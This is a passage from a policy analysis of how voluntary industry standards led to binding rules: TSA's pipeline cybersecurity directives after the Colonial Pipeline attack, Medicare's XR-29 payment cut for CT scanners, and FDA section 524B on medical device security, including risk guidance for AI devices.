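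The second argument had some merit, since a detailed rule on computer security can be out of date before it takes effect. The first argument required evidence that operators were following the guidelines, which TSA did not have. TSA staff visited individual companies, but the agency did not track adoption across the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). Without that data, nobody could have compiled a table for pipelines like the one for connected devices.

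The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US federal audit office, had found in 2018 that TSA had too few staff and outdated risk assessments, and that there was uncertainty about what its security standards contained and how well they worked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security*. These findings concerned the agency more than the operators, but they meant that TSA could not give Congress much assurance that the voluntary approach was working.

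Congress had considered mandatory rules earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service, an April 2011 White House proposal and a 2012 Senate bill would both have required cybersecurity regulations for pipelines and other critical infrastructure. A revised version of the bill, which permitted regulations but focused on voluntary measures, also did not become law.

### Nineteen days from attack to directive

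On 8 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had halted operations because of a ransomware attack (Department of Homeland Security (2021)). TSA attributes the attack to DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia. The company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline for a week to protect its control systems, and drivers along the East Coast queued for petrol.

TSA issued its first binding directive on 27 May, nineteen days after the announcement. It used an emergency power that lets it skip public consultation, although a directive issued this way lapses after 90 days unless a government oversight board ratifies it. Operators of critical pipelines had to name a cybersecurity coordinator and report incidents within 12 hours, a limit TSA later relaxed to 24. They also had to compare their security with TSA's guidelines, which were still not binding, and identify how they would close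 any gaps.

A second directive followed on 19 July. It ordered specific defences against ransomware, a review of how each operator's computer networks were designed, and a plan for responding to attacks. Within a year TSA decided that this directive was too rigid for companies with very different systems. The version of July 2022 set four results that each operator must achieve:

- Separate office networks from control systems, so that one can keep running safely if an attacker gets into the other.
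- Keep unauthorised people out of critical systems.
- Monitor those systems continuously for threats and correct anomalies.
- Install security updates in good time, starting with the greatest risks.

Each operator writes a plan showing how it will achieve these results, and TSA must approve it. Compliance is easier to inspect than under a guideline, because TSA can compare what a company does with what it promised. The approach also leaves room for industry standards. When TSA renewed the directive in July 2023, Jason Christopher of Dragos, which had a commercial interest because it sells security services to such companies, told SecurityWeek that operators could use various standards they already followed.

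API published the third edition of Standard 1164 on 18 August 2021, a month after the second directive. More than 70 organisations, including TSA and NIST, had contributed since 2017, according to the American Petroleum Institute's *New Edition of Cybersecurity Standard for Pipelines Provides Comprehensive Approach* (2021). The new edition covered all control system cybersecurity, while the previous one covered only remote monitoring and control. It also set requirements for isolating control systems from other networks, and this isolation became the first of TSA's four results.

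By then operators had a legal duty, and the standard could serve only as a way of meeting it. API presented the standard as a tool for operators to use in the security programmes TSA required. It is hard to tell how much the standard influenced the directives. TSA had helped to write the new edition, and the standard and the directives both draw on ideas in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, so similar wording would not prove that either copied the other.

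### A permanent rule that is still a proposal

TSA has kept renewing the emergency measures, and it extended similar duties to higher-risk railways in December 2021. The TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) estimates that the second directive and the voluntary reviews together take about 100 pipeline operators 80,231 hours a year, or about 800 hours each.

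In November 2022 TSA asked for views on a permanent rule. The 35 commenters included API and the main pipeline associations. Some still argued that voluntary measures were enough, but industry comments generally supported a rule that built on the existing directives, and many praised the flexible version of those directives. Operators that had to accept regulation preferred a kind they already knew how to follow and urged TSA to rely on existing standards. Most opposed a requirement to pay outside assessors.

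TSA published its proposal on 7 November 2024. It would apply to 293 transport companies, including 115 pipeline operators, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. Pipeline operators would need a TSA-approved security programme, with a yearly evaluation and a plan for testing their defences. TSA based the requirements on NIST's framework and the performance goals of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), both voluntary government documents.

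The comment period closed in February 2025, and TSA had still not issued a final rule in late June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service warned that President Trump's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay the rule or narrow its scope. The Coast Guard, which had also relied on guidance, has already finished its rule for ships and ports, and the rule's incident reporting requirements took effect in July 2025. Once TSA and CISA finish their rules, a pipeline company with a port terminal might have to report the same incident under all three, with different deadlines and definitions.

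Pipeline cybersecurity has been compulsory for more than five years under a series of temporary measures. Physical security is still mostly voluntary, and TSA plans to continue its voluntary reviews of it even if the permanent cybersecurity rule takes effect.

### Did the voluntary years delay the law?

British ministers published their code in October 2018 and were planning a law by early 2020, so most of the five and a half years before the duties took effect went on consultation, legislation and time for firms to prepare. The code may have shortened that work by giving officials and manufacturers three existing guidelines to debate. It probably delayed the decision to legislate by a year or two at most. The delay could be longer if the industry's earlier guidance had also held ministers back, but there is no evidence that it did.

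The delay was much longer for pipelines. Fourteen years passed between the 2007 statute and the first directive, and for much of that time the regulator cited voluntary programmes as a reason not to regulate. This is better evidence of pre-emption than the bank AI case, where no official seems to have given such a reason. The delay also happened because TSA was short of staff and thought regulation too slow, and because Congress failed to agree on a cybersecurity bill. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms are protected mainly by the difficulty of getting the public to demand a rule, and the attack removed that protection.

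TSA's quick use of an emergency power to issue the first directive weakens its claim that the government could not write rules fast enough. The second directive gives the claim some support, because TSA wrote it in a hurry and had to replace its detailed requirements within a year. A rule drafted without the rush in 2018, after GAO's warnings, might have avoided both the wait and the rewrite, though nobody can say whether it would have stopped the attack on Colonial.

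Measurement affected how the two voluntary periods ended. In Britain, the Foundation's survey produced a figure that rose too slowly, and Parliament could debate a narrow remedy before a disaster forced it to act. TSA and the pipeline industry could go on describing voluntary security as adequate because no comparable figure showed otherwise. The British figure was probably not decisive, since ministers had begun to consider legislation when the survey was only in its second year, but it made waiting much harder to defend.

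Both countries used the voluntary texts as drafts for law, but in different ways. Britain took only three items from a list. TSA first made operators assess themselves against its guidelines, then wrote its own requirements, and finally based its proposed rule on NIST's more general framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management* found that voluntary partnerships in oil and gas were generally most developed in parts of the industry with a history of federal oversight or interest. Rules and voluntary standards in those parts often emerged together. This suggests that trade associations do more work on voluntary standards when a regulator is already watching, so the threat of law may also have helped shape the drafts that legislators use.

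## CT scanner dose: a trade standard that Medicare turned into a payment rule

CT (computed tomography) scanners build cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays. Under a 2014 US law, Medicare, the public insurer that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, pays less for scans on machines that do not meet a standard written by the manufacturers' trade association. Hospitals may still use those machines if they accept the lower payment, whereas Britain and the US replaced voluntary security guidance with duties that firms had to meet.

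### The overdoses of 2009

In August 2009 a patient complained to Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles of patchy hair loss after a brain perfusion scan, a CT scan that follows dye through the brain to help diagnose a stroke, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA CT overdose probe focuses on Cedars-Sinai*. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues radiation alert after CT brain perfusion overexposure* reported that over 18 months, 206 patients there had received doses of 3 to 4 gray, a unit of absorbed radiation, instead of the expected maximum of 0.5.

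By October 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, according to its *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010). The true number may be higher, because a dose well above normal can go unnoticed if it doesn't cause hair loss or reddened skin, though it may still raise the patient's risk of cancer.

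GE Healthcare and Toshiba made the scanners. The FDA found that the machines did not overexpose patients when hospitals followed the manufacturers' specifications, and that neither company had broken FDA rules. It concluded that hospitals had probably used the scanners improperly, but it also wanted manufacturers to improve their instructions and training and to add software checks against unintended high doses.

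### The manufacturers' first response

The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA) represents scanner makers through its imaging division, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance (MITA). On 25 February 2010, the day before a House of Representatives hearing on medical radiation, MITA announced that its members would add dose warnings to their scanners. Operators would have to confirm that they were sure when they saw a yellow message, and a red one could block the scan if the hospital enabled that setting. AuntMinnie's *MITA unveils radiation dose warning system for CT scanners* called this an attempt to get ahead of the issue. MITA's director, Dave Fisher, denied that the timing was related to the FDA or Congress, according to MDedge's *CT Makers Unveil 'Dose Check' Safety Features*. All five manufacturers named in that report took part.

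Each hospital would set its own warning levels because, Fisher said, no agreed reference doses existed for all types of scan and waiting for them would delay the warnings. MITA also called for wider mandatory accreditation of imaging facilities and minimum standards for their staff, which would have applied to its members' customers.

NEMA published the warnings as a standard called Dose Check in October 2010, with contributions from the FDA. A month later, the FDA asked for more in its *Letter to the Medical Imaging Technology Alliance Regarding CT Recommendations* (2010), including a pop-up message whenever the expected dose index reached 1 Gy, but it set no deadline. The agency had held hearings that March on requiring design changes, so Dose Check may have reduced the pressure for a rule, though no official appears to have said so.

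### What XR-29 adds to a scan

In 2013 NEMA combined Dose Check with three other features in a standard called XR-29. The features work at different points in a scan, as in this hypothetical example of a child with a head injury:

1. The operator selects a reference protocol, a set of settings that the manufacturer has loaded for a particular kind of scan. XR-29 requires protocols for both adults and children, so the operator need not start from adult settings.
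2. The scanner estimates the dose index, a standard measure of its radiation output, which is not the same as the dose to this child's skin. If the estimate exceeds a level the hospital has set, Dose Check warns the operator. Above a higher level it can require a login before the scan goes ahead.
3. During the scan, automatic exposure control adjusts the radiation to the part of the body in the beam, because some tissues absorb more than others.
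4. Afterwards, the scanner produces a dose report in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The hospital can add it to the child's record or compare it with reports from other scans.

Dose Check is the feature most directly aimed at the 2009 overdoses. An alert at 1 Gy, the level the FDA suggested for brain perfusion scans, would probably have appeared before each of the Cedars-Sinai scans. Reviewing dose reports could have exposed the problem within weeks, but XR-29 doesn't require anyone to review them.

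The inclusion of automatic exposure control is harder to justify. The FDA had warned that it could increase the dose if operators left the default values unchecked. In its letter to MITA, the agency gave brain perfusion as an example of a scan that the feature might complicate without reducing the dose. Automatic control can still be useful for other scans, but a hospital needs trained staff as well as a conforming machine.

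### How the standard became a payment rule

Congress gave XR-29 legal force in the Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014, a law best known for postponing a cut in doctors' fees. CMS's *Payment Reduction for Computed Tomography (CT) Diagnostic Imaging Services* (2015), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out the mechanism:

- A clinic adds a code to its claim if it used a scanner that lacks any of the four features.
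- Medicare then cuts the technical component, which pays for the scan itself and not for the doctor who interprets it. The cut was 5 per cent in 2016 and has been 15 per cent since 2017.
- The clinic cannot charge the patient for the difference.
- Accreditation bodies check what clinics have declared as part of their periodic reviews.

The cut covers outpatient scans in hospitals, doctors' offices and imaging centres, but not inpatient scans. Hospital and radiology groups asked for a delay, partly because hospitals plan large purchases about 18 months ahead. Medicare went ahead on schedule, as Imaging Technology News (2015) reported.

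Medicare gave the trade standard force through payment, by making it more expensive for clinics to keep old scanners. The added expense depended on how many Medicare outpatients a clinic scanned. Browser makers have a stronger sanction, because they can put a certificate issuer out of business.

### When is an upgrade worth the money?

Suppose Medicare pays $200 for the technical component of each scan. A busy clinic scans ten Medicare outpatients a day, 250 days a year, and a small clinic scans three a day. Each has one non-conforming scanner that would cost $100,000 to upgrade.

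| | Busy clinic | Small clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare scans a year | 2,500 | 750 |
| Technical payments a year | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Yearly loss at 5% | $25,000 | $7,500 |
| Yearly loss at 15% | $75,000 | $22,500 |
| Time for the upgrade to pay for itself at 5% | 4 years | 13 years |
| Time for the upgrade to pay for itself at 15% | 16 months | 4 years 5 months |

The higher rate gives the busy clinic a clear reason to upgrade, but the small clinic might reasonably pay the penalty until it replaces the scanner anyway. Actual upgrade prices ranged from $20,000 to $200,000, according to *Two Reasons Why CT Providers Shouldn't Panic About XR-29* (Freiherr, 2015), while GE updated many of its machines free.

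A new scanner is much harder to justify on these grounds. Freiherr reports a price of $300,000 to $400,000, plus $250,000 to $500,000 for site work. At 15 per cent, the busy clinic would take seven to twelve years to recover the total, and a GE executive put the average life of a scanner at seven or eight years.

Hospitals with several scanners could save money by sending Medicare outpatients to a conforming machine and keeping the old one for everybody else. A Siemens product manager told Yeager (2016), in *Where Are We With XR-29?*, that this was not uncommon. It avoids the penalty without making the old scanner safer for the patients still scanned on it.

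### Uptake before and after the cut

Industry estimates of how many scanners already met the standard conflict. In July 2014, Fisher, who had moved from MITA to Siemens, wrote in *Setting the Standard* that the "vast majority" of installed scanners met it (Fisher, 2014). Three months later, his successor at MITA said that a third could not even be upgraded, according to *I want YOU to lower the dose!* (Chamoff, 2014). MITA later estimated that when the payment cut began, one-third of scanners conformed, one-third could be upgraded and one-third could not.

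In an August 2015 survey by AHRA, an association of imaging managers, 56 per cent of respondents said they did not comply with the standard, and 36 per cent expected still not to comply when the payment cut took effect. For January 2016, 249 of 425 respondents (59 per cent) reported full compliance, 120 partial compliance and 56 none. Full compliance had risen from about 44 per cent five months earlier, although the two surveys may have reached different facilities. Most of the partly compliant sites that answered a follow-up question expected to comply fully by January 2017, when the penalty would triple.

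The approaching cut probably explains part of that rise. CareMount Medical, a doctors' group in New York State, accepted the 5 per cent penalty on three scanners but bought upgrades from an outside company before the rate reached 15 per cent. Free updates also helped. By September 2016, 75 per cent of GE's installed scanners met the standard, and the rest were on average more than 12 years old, according to Dubinsky (2016).

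No survey appears to have measured compliance after the penalty rose to 15 per cent. Medicare could calculate a figure from the codes on its claims, but it does not seem to have published one. That figure would miss clinics that wrongly leave the code off. MITA, the manufacturers' trade body, asked what would happen to such clinics in a 2016 letter to Medicare, *Meeting with CT Stakeholders to Discuss Determination and Documentation of Compliance*.

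Congress later used the same method, a payment cut, to move hospitals from older X-ray systems to digital radiography. AuntMinnie's *IMV* reports that digital radiography grew from half of the installed base in 2015 to 80 per cent. It had also grown quickly in the five years before the law, so the payment cut cannot explain the whole increase.

### A feature can be present and switched off

A hospital can have a conforming scanner without using its safety features. Yeager found that sites could delete dose reports as soon as the scanner produced them. A marketing manager at Philips described night staff who could not proceed with a scan because nobody awake had the password. Some hospitals responded by turning off the locking feature, which removed the protection against unapproved high doses.

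Checks were also weak, at least at the start. Medicare required only a certificate, not a test of the equipment, and the rules did not make clear who could issue one. CMS told government inspectors in *Computed Tomography (CT) Compliance Clarifications* (2016) that they had no role in judging compliance, which it left to the accreditation bodies. GE executive Ken Denison told the trade journalist Skoufalos that no customer had ever called in a panic about a Medicare audit, and that physicists were frustrated by how many sites did not use the features.

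### Did patients receive less radiation?

There is no good evidence that dose fell because of XR-29 or the payment cut. No published study appears to compare patients' doses before and after the cut, or to use a dose registry (a database of doses from many hospitals) to separate the standard's effect from other changes. Denison said he knew of no reports of excessive doses since the original incidents, and concluded that the standard was working. The absence of reports is weak evidence, partly because visible injuries were rare to begin with and, as the FDA warned, smaller overdoses can go unnoticed.

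Even a clear fall in average dose would be hard to interpret. In January 2015, a year before the payment cut, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began requiring them to monitor and reduce CT dose. Scanners were also improving in ways that XR-29 does not cover. *Does Iterative Reconstruction Lower CT Radiation Dose*, a 2013 study of 15,000 examinations, looked at software that can produce a usable image from less radiation. After the software was introduced, the median dose fell by 35 per cent for scans of the aorta and 20 per cent for scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. A hospital that replaced an old scanner because of the payment cut might also have gained this software, so the law could have reduced dose indirectly.

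Researchers could test this by comparing hospitals that depended heavily on Medicare outpatients with hospitals that had few of them. The payment cut gave the first group a much stronger reason to upgrade, whether or not they had been careful about dose before. The comparison would have to adjust for differences in patients' age and in the types of scan.

### Did the manufacturers write a standard to sell scanners?

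MITA says its members account for more than 90 per cent of the world market for medical imaging technology. These members wrote the standard, and Siemens Healthcare also publicly supported the payment cut. A third of installed scanners could not meet the standard through a manufacturer's upgrade, and an industry source told Freiherr that the prospect of the cut was driving many purchases.

Independent companies that repair older scanners had more specific complaints, which Iversen (2017) reported in *Is XR-29 hurting independent service providers?* Their trade association's lawyer said some manufacturers were pursuing the business of clinics that had contacted them only for a certificate. One repair company alleged that a manufacturer had designed its update not to install on certain older models. The manufacturer denied this, but acknowledged that it had not developed software for some scanners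 running the same operating system as newer ones. It said about 850 scanners were left out, with an average age of 13 years.

MITA also tried to influence who could supply the upgrades. In a 2016 letter, it warned Medicare that products from outside suppliers might endanger patients unless the scanner's manufacturer had approved them, and it offered its members' knowledge to help judge compliance. The safety concern was real, because these products connect to a machine that delivers radiation, but the warning also protected the manufacturers' sales. In February 2017 the American College of Radiology, a professional body that accredits imaging facilities, said it would accept certificates from outside suppliers whose products had FDA clearance and met its other conditions, according to DAIC's *ACR Updates Guidelines for NEMA XR-29 CT Dose Standard* (2017).

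The manufacturers reply that the features were already well established, and that physicians, physicists and technologists helped shape the standard. GE's free updates also let many of its customers avoid buying anything. Dubinsky reports that most facilities upgraded their existing scanners, although quite a few bought new ones. One analyst she quotes said many hospitals saw the rule as an opportunity to get a faster machine. The worked example above is consistent with this, because the penalty alone would rarely cover the price of a new scanner, though it may have persuaded hospitals that already wanted one to buy it.

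XR-29 required little of manufacturers, since their new scanners already complied, while hospitals bore much of the cost of replacing or upgrading old ones. The evidence does not show that manufacturers designed the standard to make old machines obsolete. As an equipment standard, XR-29 also only partly addressed overdoses that the FDA had traced to how hospitals used their scanners. NEMA has no authority over hospital staff, but Congress could have tied payment to training or to reviewing dose reports and did not.

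### From equipment to dose

The 15 per cent cut was still in force in February 2026, according to CMS's *Computed Tomography Modifier Reduction List*, and still referred to the 2013 edition of XR-29. NEMA revised Dose Check in 2019 so that an alert can appear only once during certain procedures in which doctors use the scanner to guide treatment. NEMA can keep improving its standards, but Medicare's payment rule rests on a 13-year-old text.

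In 2025 Medicare introduced a measure of CT radiation dose for programmes that link payment to performance. The measure is based on the dose patients receive, so a hospital can't improve its result just by owning a scanner with the right features. Rehani, Mataac and Li (2025) point out in *Evaluating CT Dose Variation Across Scanner Technologies* that hospitals use different mixtures of scanners, and that how this affects the results is unclear. A hospital with old machines might score badly even if its staff are careful. The measure also depends on hospitals keeping records of each scan. The reporting feature in XR-29 made those records easier to produce, although the standard let hospitals delete them.

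## Medical device security and medical AI: guidance before and after a statute

Medicare's payment cut made old CT scanners less profitable, but hospitals could keep using them. The FDA has more power over new devices, because manufacturers need its authorisation to sell most connected devices in the US. Yet until March 2023, no statute expressly required manufacturers to show the FDA that a device could resist attackers. Before then, manufacturers had three voluntary industry documents and some non-binding FDA advice.

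A cyberattack on a hospital can harm patients as well as expose their data. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) mentions the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to send patients elsewhere.

### A form, a method and a plan

The oldest of the three documents is NEMA's *Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security* (2008), or MDS2, a form that manufacturers fill in to tell hospitals which security features a product has. NEMA, the manufacturers' association that later wrote the CT standard XR-29, produced it with a society for health information technology. MITA, NEMA's imaging division, announced a longer edition in *MDS2 Standard Promotes Shared Responsibility Between Healthcare Delivery Organizations and Device Manufacturers* (2019) and again called it voluntary.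 According to the trade magazine TechNation, the new form has 240 questions on 23 security capabilities. They include whether the device installs software updates automatically and whether the manufacturer tells customers when it has approved an update.

MDS2 only requires disclosure, so a manufacturer could report that a product lacks most of the security features and still complete the form correctly. Pressure to improve security has to come from buyers, who can compare answers and make the form a condition of purchase. HigherGov's *Solicitation Attachment B* (2025) is a blank MDS2 worksheet that a government buyer attached to a tender. Manufacturers also complete the form for AI products, as in Hologic's *Genius AI Detection (GAID) PRO 1.2 MDS2* (2025), which covers software that looks for signs of cancer in breast scans. Nobody appears to have published the share of products that have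 a completed form.

The second document, *Principles for medical device security* (2016), known as TIR57, sets out a method for assessing risk. It comes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which brings together device makers, hospitals and regulators. TIR57 fits security into ISO 14971, the international standard that manufacturers already use to manage safety risks.

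The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the government on protecting the health sector, published the Joint Security Plan in 2019 and revised it in March 2024. The group that revised it had an FDA co-chair and drew on more than 200 organisations, according to the council's *Health Industry Publishes Guide for Medical Device and Health IT Security* (2024). The revised text, the council's *Medical Device and Health IT Joint Security Plan* (2024), covers a product's whole life, from first concept through suppliers, design and testing to maintenance, and ends with a way for companies to score their own progress.

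### An infusion pump under TIR57

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Todd (2024), an engineering director at the firm Full Spectrum, uses the example of a pump that can receive a new configuration file, containing default infusion settings, over Wi-Fi. A hypothetical manufacturer might take that hazard through the TIR57 steps as follows:

1. The team lists what it needs to protect, which includes the file of default settings and the pump's ability to deliver the dose that the nurse intended.
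2. It looks for threats and weaknesses. Someone on the hospital's Wi-Fi could send a false file, and the pump does not check who sent it.
3. It estimates how easily an attacker could do this. The attacker needs no password and no help from staff, so the team rates the weakness as highly exploitable.
4. It estimates the harm. If the false file changes a default rate from 2 to 20 millilitres an hour, a nurse who accepts the default gives ten times the intended dose. The team also enters this in its ISO 14971 safety assessment, because the harm is a physical injury.
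5. It compares the result with the company's own limits for acceptable risk, and finds it unacceptable.
6. It adds a control, so that the pump accepts only files that carry the hospital's digital signature. It then checks whether the control creates a new hazard. An expired signing certificate could make the pump reject a legitimate update, so the designers have it keep the last valid file and warn staff.
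7. It judges the remaining risk, records its reasons, and watches for new weaknesses after the pump goes on sale.

Step 3 differs most from ordinary safety work. Engineers can estimate from past failures how often a pump's motor will jam, but past attacks don't reliably predict the next one, because attackers adapt. Security teams instead estimate how hard an attack would be. A common scoring system breaks this into five factors, including the attacker's route into the system and whether a user has to do something first. Todd thinks it impractical to score every weakness on all five and recommends a simpler scale.

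An inspector can test whether the pump rejects an unsigned file. The ratings in steps 3 and 4 are harder to check, and a team that is late with a product has a reason to choose lower ratings. Because one weakness can affect many pumps at once, the FDA recommends that manufacturers separately describe how a device would withstand an attack that could harm several patients. Its example is a set of bedside monitors that restart at the same time while there are too few staff to watch every patient.

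Pump makers including Baxter, B. Braun and BD also helped NIST, a US government agency, build an example of a secure wireless pump system by supplying pumps and software. NIST's guide to the system is voluntary too.

### What FDA recognition gives a manufacturer

Since 1997, US device law has let the FDA "recognise" a standard by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. A manufacturer that follows a recognised standard can include a signed declaration of conformity in its application. The FDA can accept the declaration instead of full data on the points the standard covers, although it can still ask for the records behind it. Making a false declaration is illegal.

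A manufacturer that follows the standard can submit a shorter file and has a better idea of what the reviewer will accept, but approval is not guaranteed. A manufacturer may demonstrate security in some other way, but it then has to explain its method and supply the evidence, and the reviewer may have more questions. Recognition has more force than the federal bank regulators' mention of the CRI Profile because it changes what a company has to submit, but less force than a rule because manufacturers can legally choose another route.

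The FDA recognised TIR57 less than a month after AAMI's working group approved it, TechNation reported in 2016. One member of the group wrote on the blog of Black Duck, a software security company, that this was no surprise because FDA staff had contributed to the text. The industry and the FDA had in effect agreed on the method before the FDA endorsed it.

But TIR57 is a technical report that gives advice, so a company that declares conformity with it has few firm requirements to meet. AAMI later wrote SW96, a standard on the same subject with formal requirements. Two years after the FDA recognised SW96, the consultancy Emergo by UL described industry adoption as "arguably slow". Many manufacturers continued to combine ISO 14971 with TIR57. Recognition makes a standard easier to use, but a company that already has a method the FDA accepts gains little by switching.

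The report's force in European law is less direct. The German consultancy Johner Institute points out that TIR57 is not binding in itself, but that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the "state of the art". A company that ignored a widely known method would have to show that its own method was as good.

### Two per cent of product summaries

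The FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises. In *Cybersecurity Features of Digital Medical Devices*, Stern, Gordon and colleagues (2019) examined the summaries of all devices in the FDA's two main databases for 2002 to 2016. They identified software in 13.79 per cent of the devices, and only 2.13 per cent of those had a summary with any cybersecurity content.

The share rose from an average of 1.4 per cent over the first decade to 5.5 per cent in 2015 and 2016. This is consistent with a response to the FDA's first guidance on security in applications, issued in 2014. TIR57 appeared only in the middle of 2016 and the Joint Security Plan in 2019, so neither can explain much of the rise. Press coverage of hacked devices and the spread of wireless products could also have contributed. The share ranged from zero to 22.2 per cent across medical fields.

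These figures measure what manufacturers told the public, so they do not show that 98 per cent of devices were insecure. A manufacturer could leave a pump's good security out of its summary, or mention passwords that were easy to guess. Stern and colleagues concluded that manufacturers and regulators should make this information easier to find.

A second source is a survey of companies' practices. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a non-profit partnership between industry and government, turned the Joint Security Plan into 44 questions, and 17 manufacturers answered the first round, according to HealthITSecurity's *MDIC Releases Medical Device Security Maturity Benchmarking Report*. Their average score for 2022 was 1.51 on a scale from 0 to 5. The industry's true average was probably lower, because the companies scored themselves and those that volunteer for a security survey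 are probably more interested in security than others. Three years after the plan appeared, even firms that took it seriously had mostly not put its recommendations into practice.

Some people in government thought the FDA was doing too little with the powers it had. A 2018 report by the health department's inspector general, *FDA Should Further Integrate Its Review of Cybersecurity Into the Premarket Review*, recommended that the agency make cybersecurity a fuller part of its review of devices before they go on sale.

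### Section 524B

Congress acted in December 2022, in a provision of a larger act on food and drugs. It added section 524B to the main US law on medical devices, and the new section has applied to applications since 29 March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", which is a device that meets three conditions:

- It includes software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised.
- It can connect to the internet.
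- It has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

The law requires three kinds of information in the application, and all three had already appeared in voluntary texts.

| What section 524B requires | Where similar advice had appeared |
|---|---|
| A plan to monitor and fix weaknesses found after sale, including a procedure for outsiders to report them | FDA guidance on devices already on the market, 2016 |
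| Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and updates to keep them so | FDA guidance on applications, 2014; TIR57; the Joint Security Plan |
| A software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device | FDA draft guidance, 2018 |

A list of a device's components helps a hospital when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component. Without the list, staff have to ask each manufacturer whether its products contain that component.

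The immediate source material was therefore mostly the FDA's own guidance, followed by the industry documents. The two are hard to separate because FDA staff helped write TIR57 and lead work on the Joint Security Plan. There is no sign that the industry's documents delayed the law. Congress acted eight years after the FDA's first guidance and three years after the Joint Security Plan.

The statute is short and leaves the detail to others. The FDA may add requirements by regulation but does not have to. It has instead kept revising its guidance, which is still formally non-binding. According to the Federal Register (2025), the June 2025 version identified the information the FDA generally considers necessary for cyber devices to meet the new law. A manufacturer could propose something different, but few would want to disagree with the agency that decides whether they can sell their product.

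The FDA replaced that version in February 2026, a day after new rules on manufacturers' quality systems took effect. Those rules incorporate by reference the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, an international quality management standard, so a private text has become compulsory. As with XR-29, the law refers to a fixed edition. The new guidance lists an industry document, the Joint Security Plan, as one possible framework for developing secure products, and cites two others, TIR57 and SW96, for how security and safety assessments should fit together. These voluntary documents became more useful once the statute created a duty that they could help meet.

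### Refusals and file quality after the law

From October 2023 the FDA could refuse to accept an application that lacked the security information, according to Medical Device Network. When it refuses one, it returns the file without beginning its full review, which delays the manufacturer. The FDA does not seem to have published how many applications it has refused on this ground, so the most obvious measure of the law's effect is unavailable.

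Some evidence on the quality of the files comes from Blue Goat Cyber, which helps manufacturers prepare their applications. The company counted the faults that the FDA raised in more than 30 letters to its clients. In 90 per cent of the letters, the FDA raised a problem with the software bill of materials. This list of components was rarely missing, but it usually lacked some of the required data about them. The company says that its percentages are not rates for all applications. It also sells help with these problems, and manufacturers in difficulty are more likely to hire it.

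Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, read the product summaries of all 168 such devices that the agency authorised in 2024 and found that 91, or 54.2 per cent, mentioned cybersecurity. That is about ten times the 5.5 per cent in the last two years that Stern and colleagues studied, but the two groups of devices differ. Almarie and colleagues studied only AI devices, three-quarters of them in radiology, where products usually exchange images over a hospital network.

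Most of the 168 devices went through the FDA after the law took effect, and software that analyses scans will often count as a cyber device. Some of the other 77 must therefore have had security documents in their applications that their public summaries did not mention. This means the summaries understate what manufacturers gave the FDA, and the same was probably true in Stern and colleagues' period.

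In MDIC's survey, which covers the years before and after the law, the average score rose from 1.51 to 1.86 in the 2023 round. MDIC called this a "slight uptick" and said that the average "remains notably low", with the industry still between developing ideas and carrying them out. The rise may not be real, because more companies took part and MDIC had refined its method. Announcing its next report, MDIC (2025) said that security is improving but gave no average. It also said that companies using any framework to measure their maturity outperformed those that did not, though well-run companies may simply be more likely to use one.

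The law does not apply to devices that hospitals already own. A pump authorised in 2020 can stay in use without a bill of materials unless the manufacturer applies for permission to sell a changed version. Hospitals replace equipment slowly, so any fall in attacks or injuries would take years to appear. No study seems to have looked for one yet.

Besides risking a refused application, a manufacturer that fails to maintain the required security processes now commits a prohibited act under device law. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) identifies a further risk of a case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain government money by deception. A manufacturer could face such a case if it sold devices to public hospitals while misrepresenting their security.

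The industry accepted regulation in principle more readily than the paperwork it required. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the trade association AdvaMed had objected to an earlier draft of the FDA's guidance because it did not make clear what low-risk devices needed. Philips made a similar complaint. The current guidance has an appendix on scaling documentation to risk, and explains that a simple thermometer with no connections needs few controls, while a networked one needs more. The complaint persists, however. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports that companies are often surprised by detailed questions about devices with no internet connection and, for example, a single USB port.

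### Risk guidance for AI devices

AAMI has also applied the TIR57 approach to AI. Its guidance on AI risk management, numbered 34971 and first published in 2022, keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds hazards typical of machine learning, such as training data that omit some kinds of patient, staff who trust the software too much, and systems that change as they learn.

A manufacturer might train software to detect strokes in brain scans, using scans mostly from one brand of scanner. A conventional safety assessment might test whether the software crashes. Under 34971, the manufacturer would also ask whether the software misses more strokes on other scanners, and whether a tired radiologist would notice. It might then test the software on several brands, list those brands in the instructions, and check results after sale. The guidance does not set a limit on missed strokes. As with TIR57, the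 manufacturer sets the limit and the FDA judges the result.

The FDA has recognised 34971, which gives it the same intermediate status as TIR57. Nobody seems to have counted how many manufacturers use it. Almarie and colleagues' figures suggest that the issues it covers have not yet had much effect on what companies publish. Only 26 of the 168 summaries, or 15.5 per cent, reported patients' race or ethnicity, and only 49 reported both how often the software catches a disease and how often it correctly rules one out, the basic measures of accuracy. Companies may have done this work without publishing it, so these shares are also a minimum.

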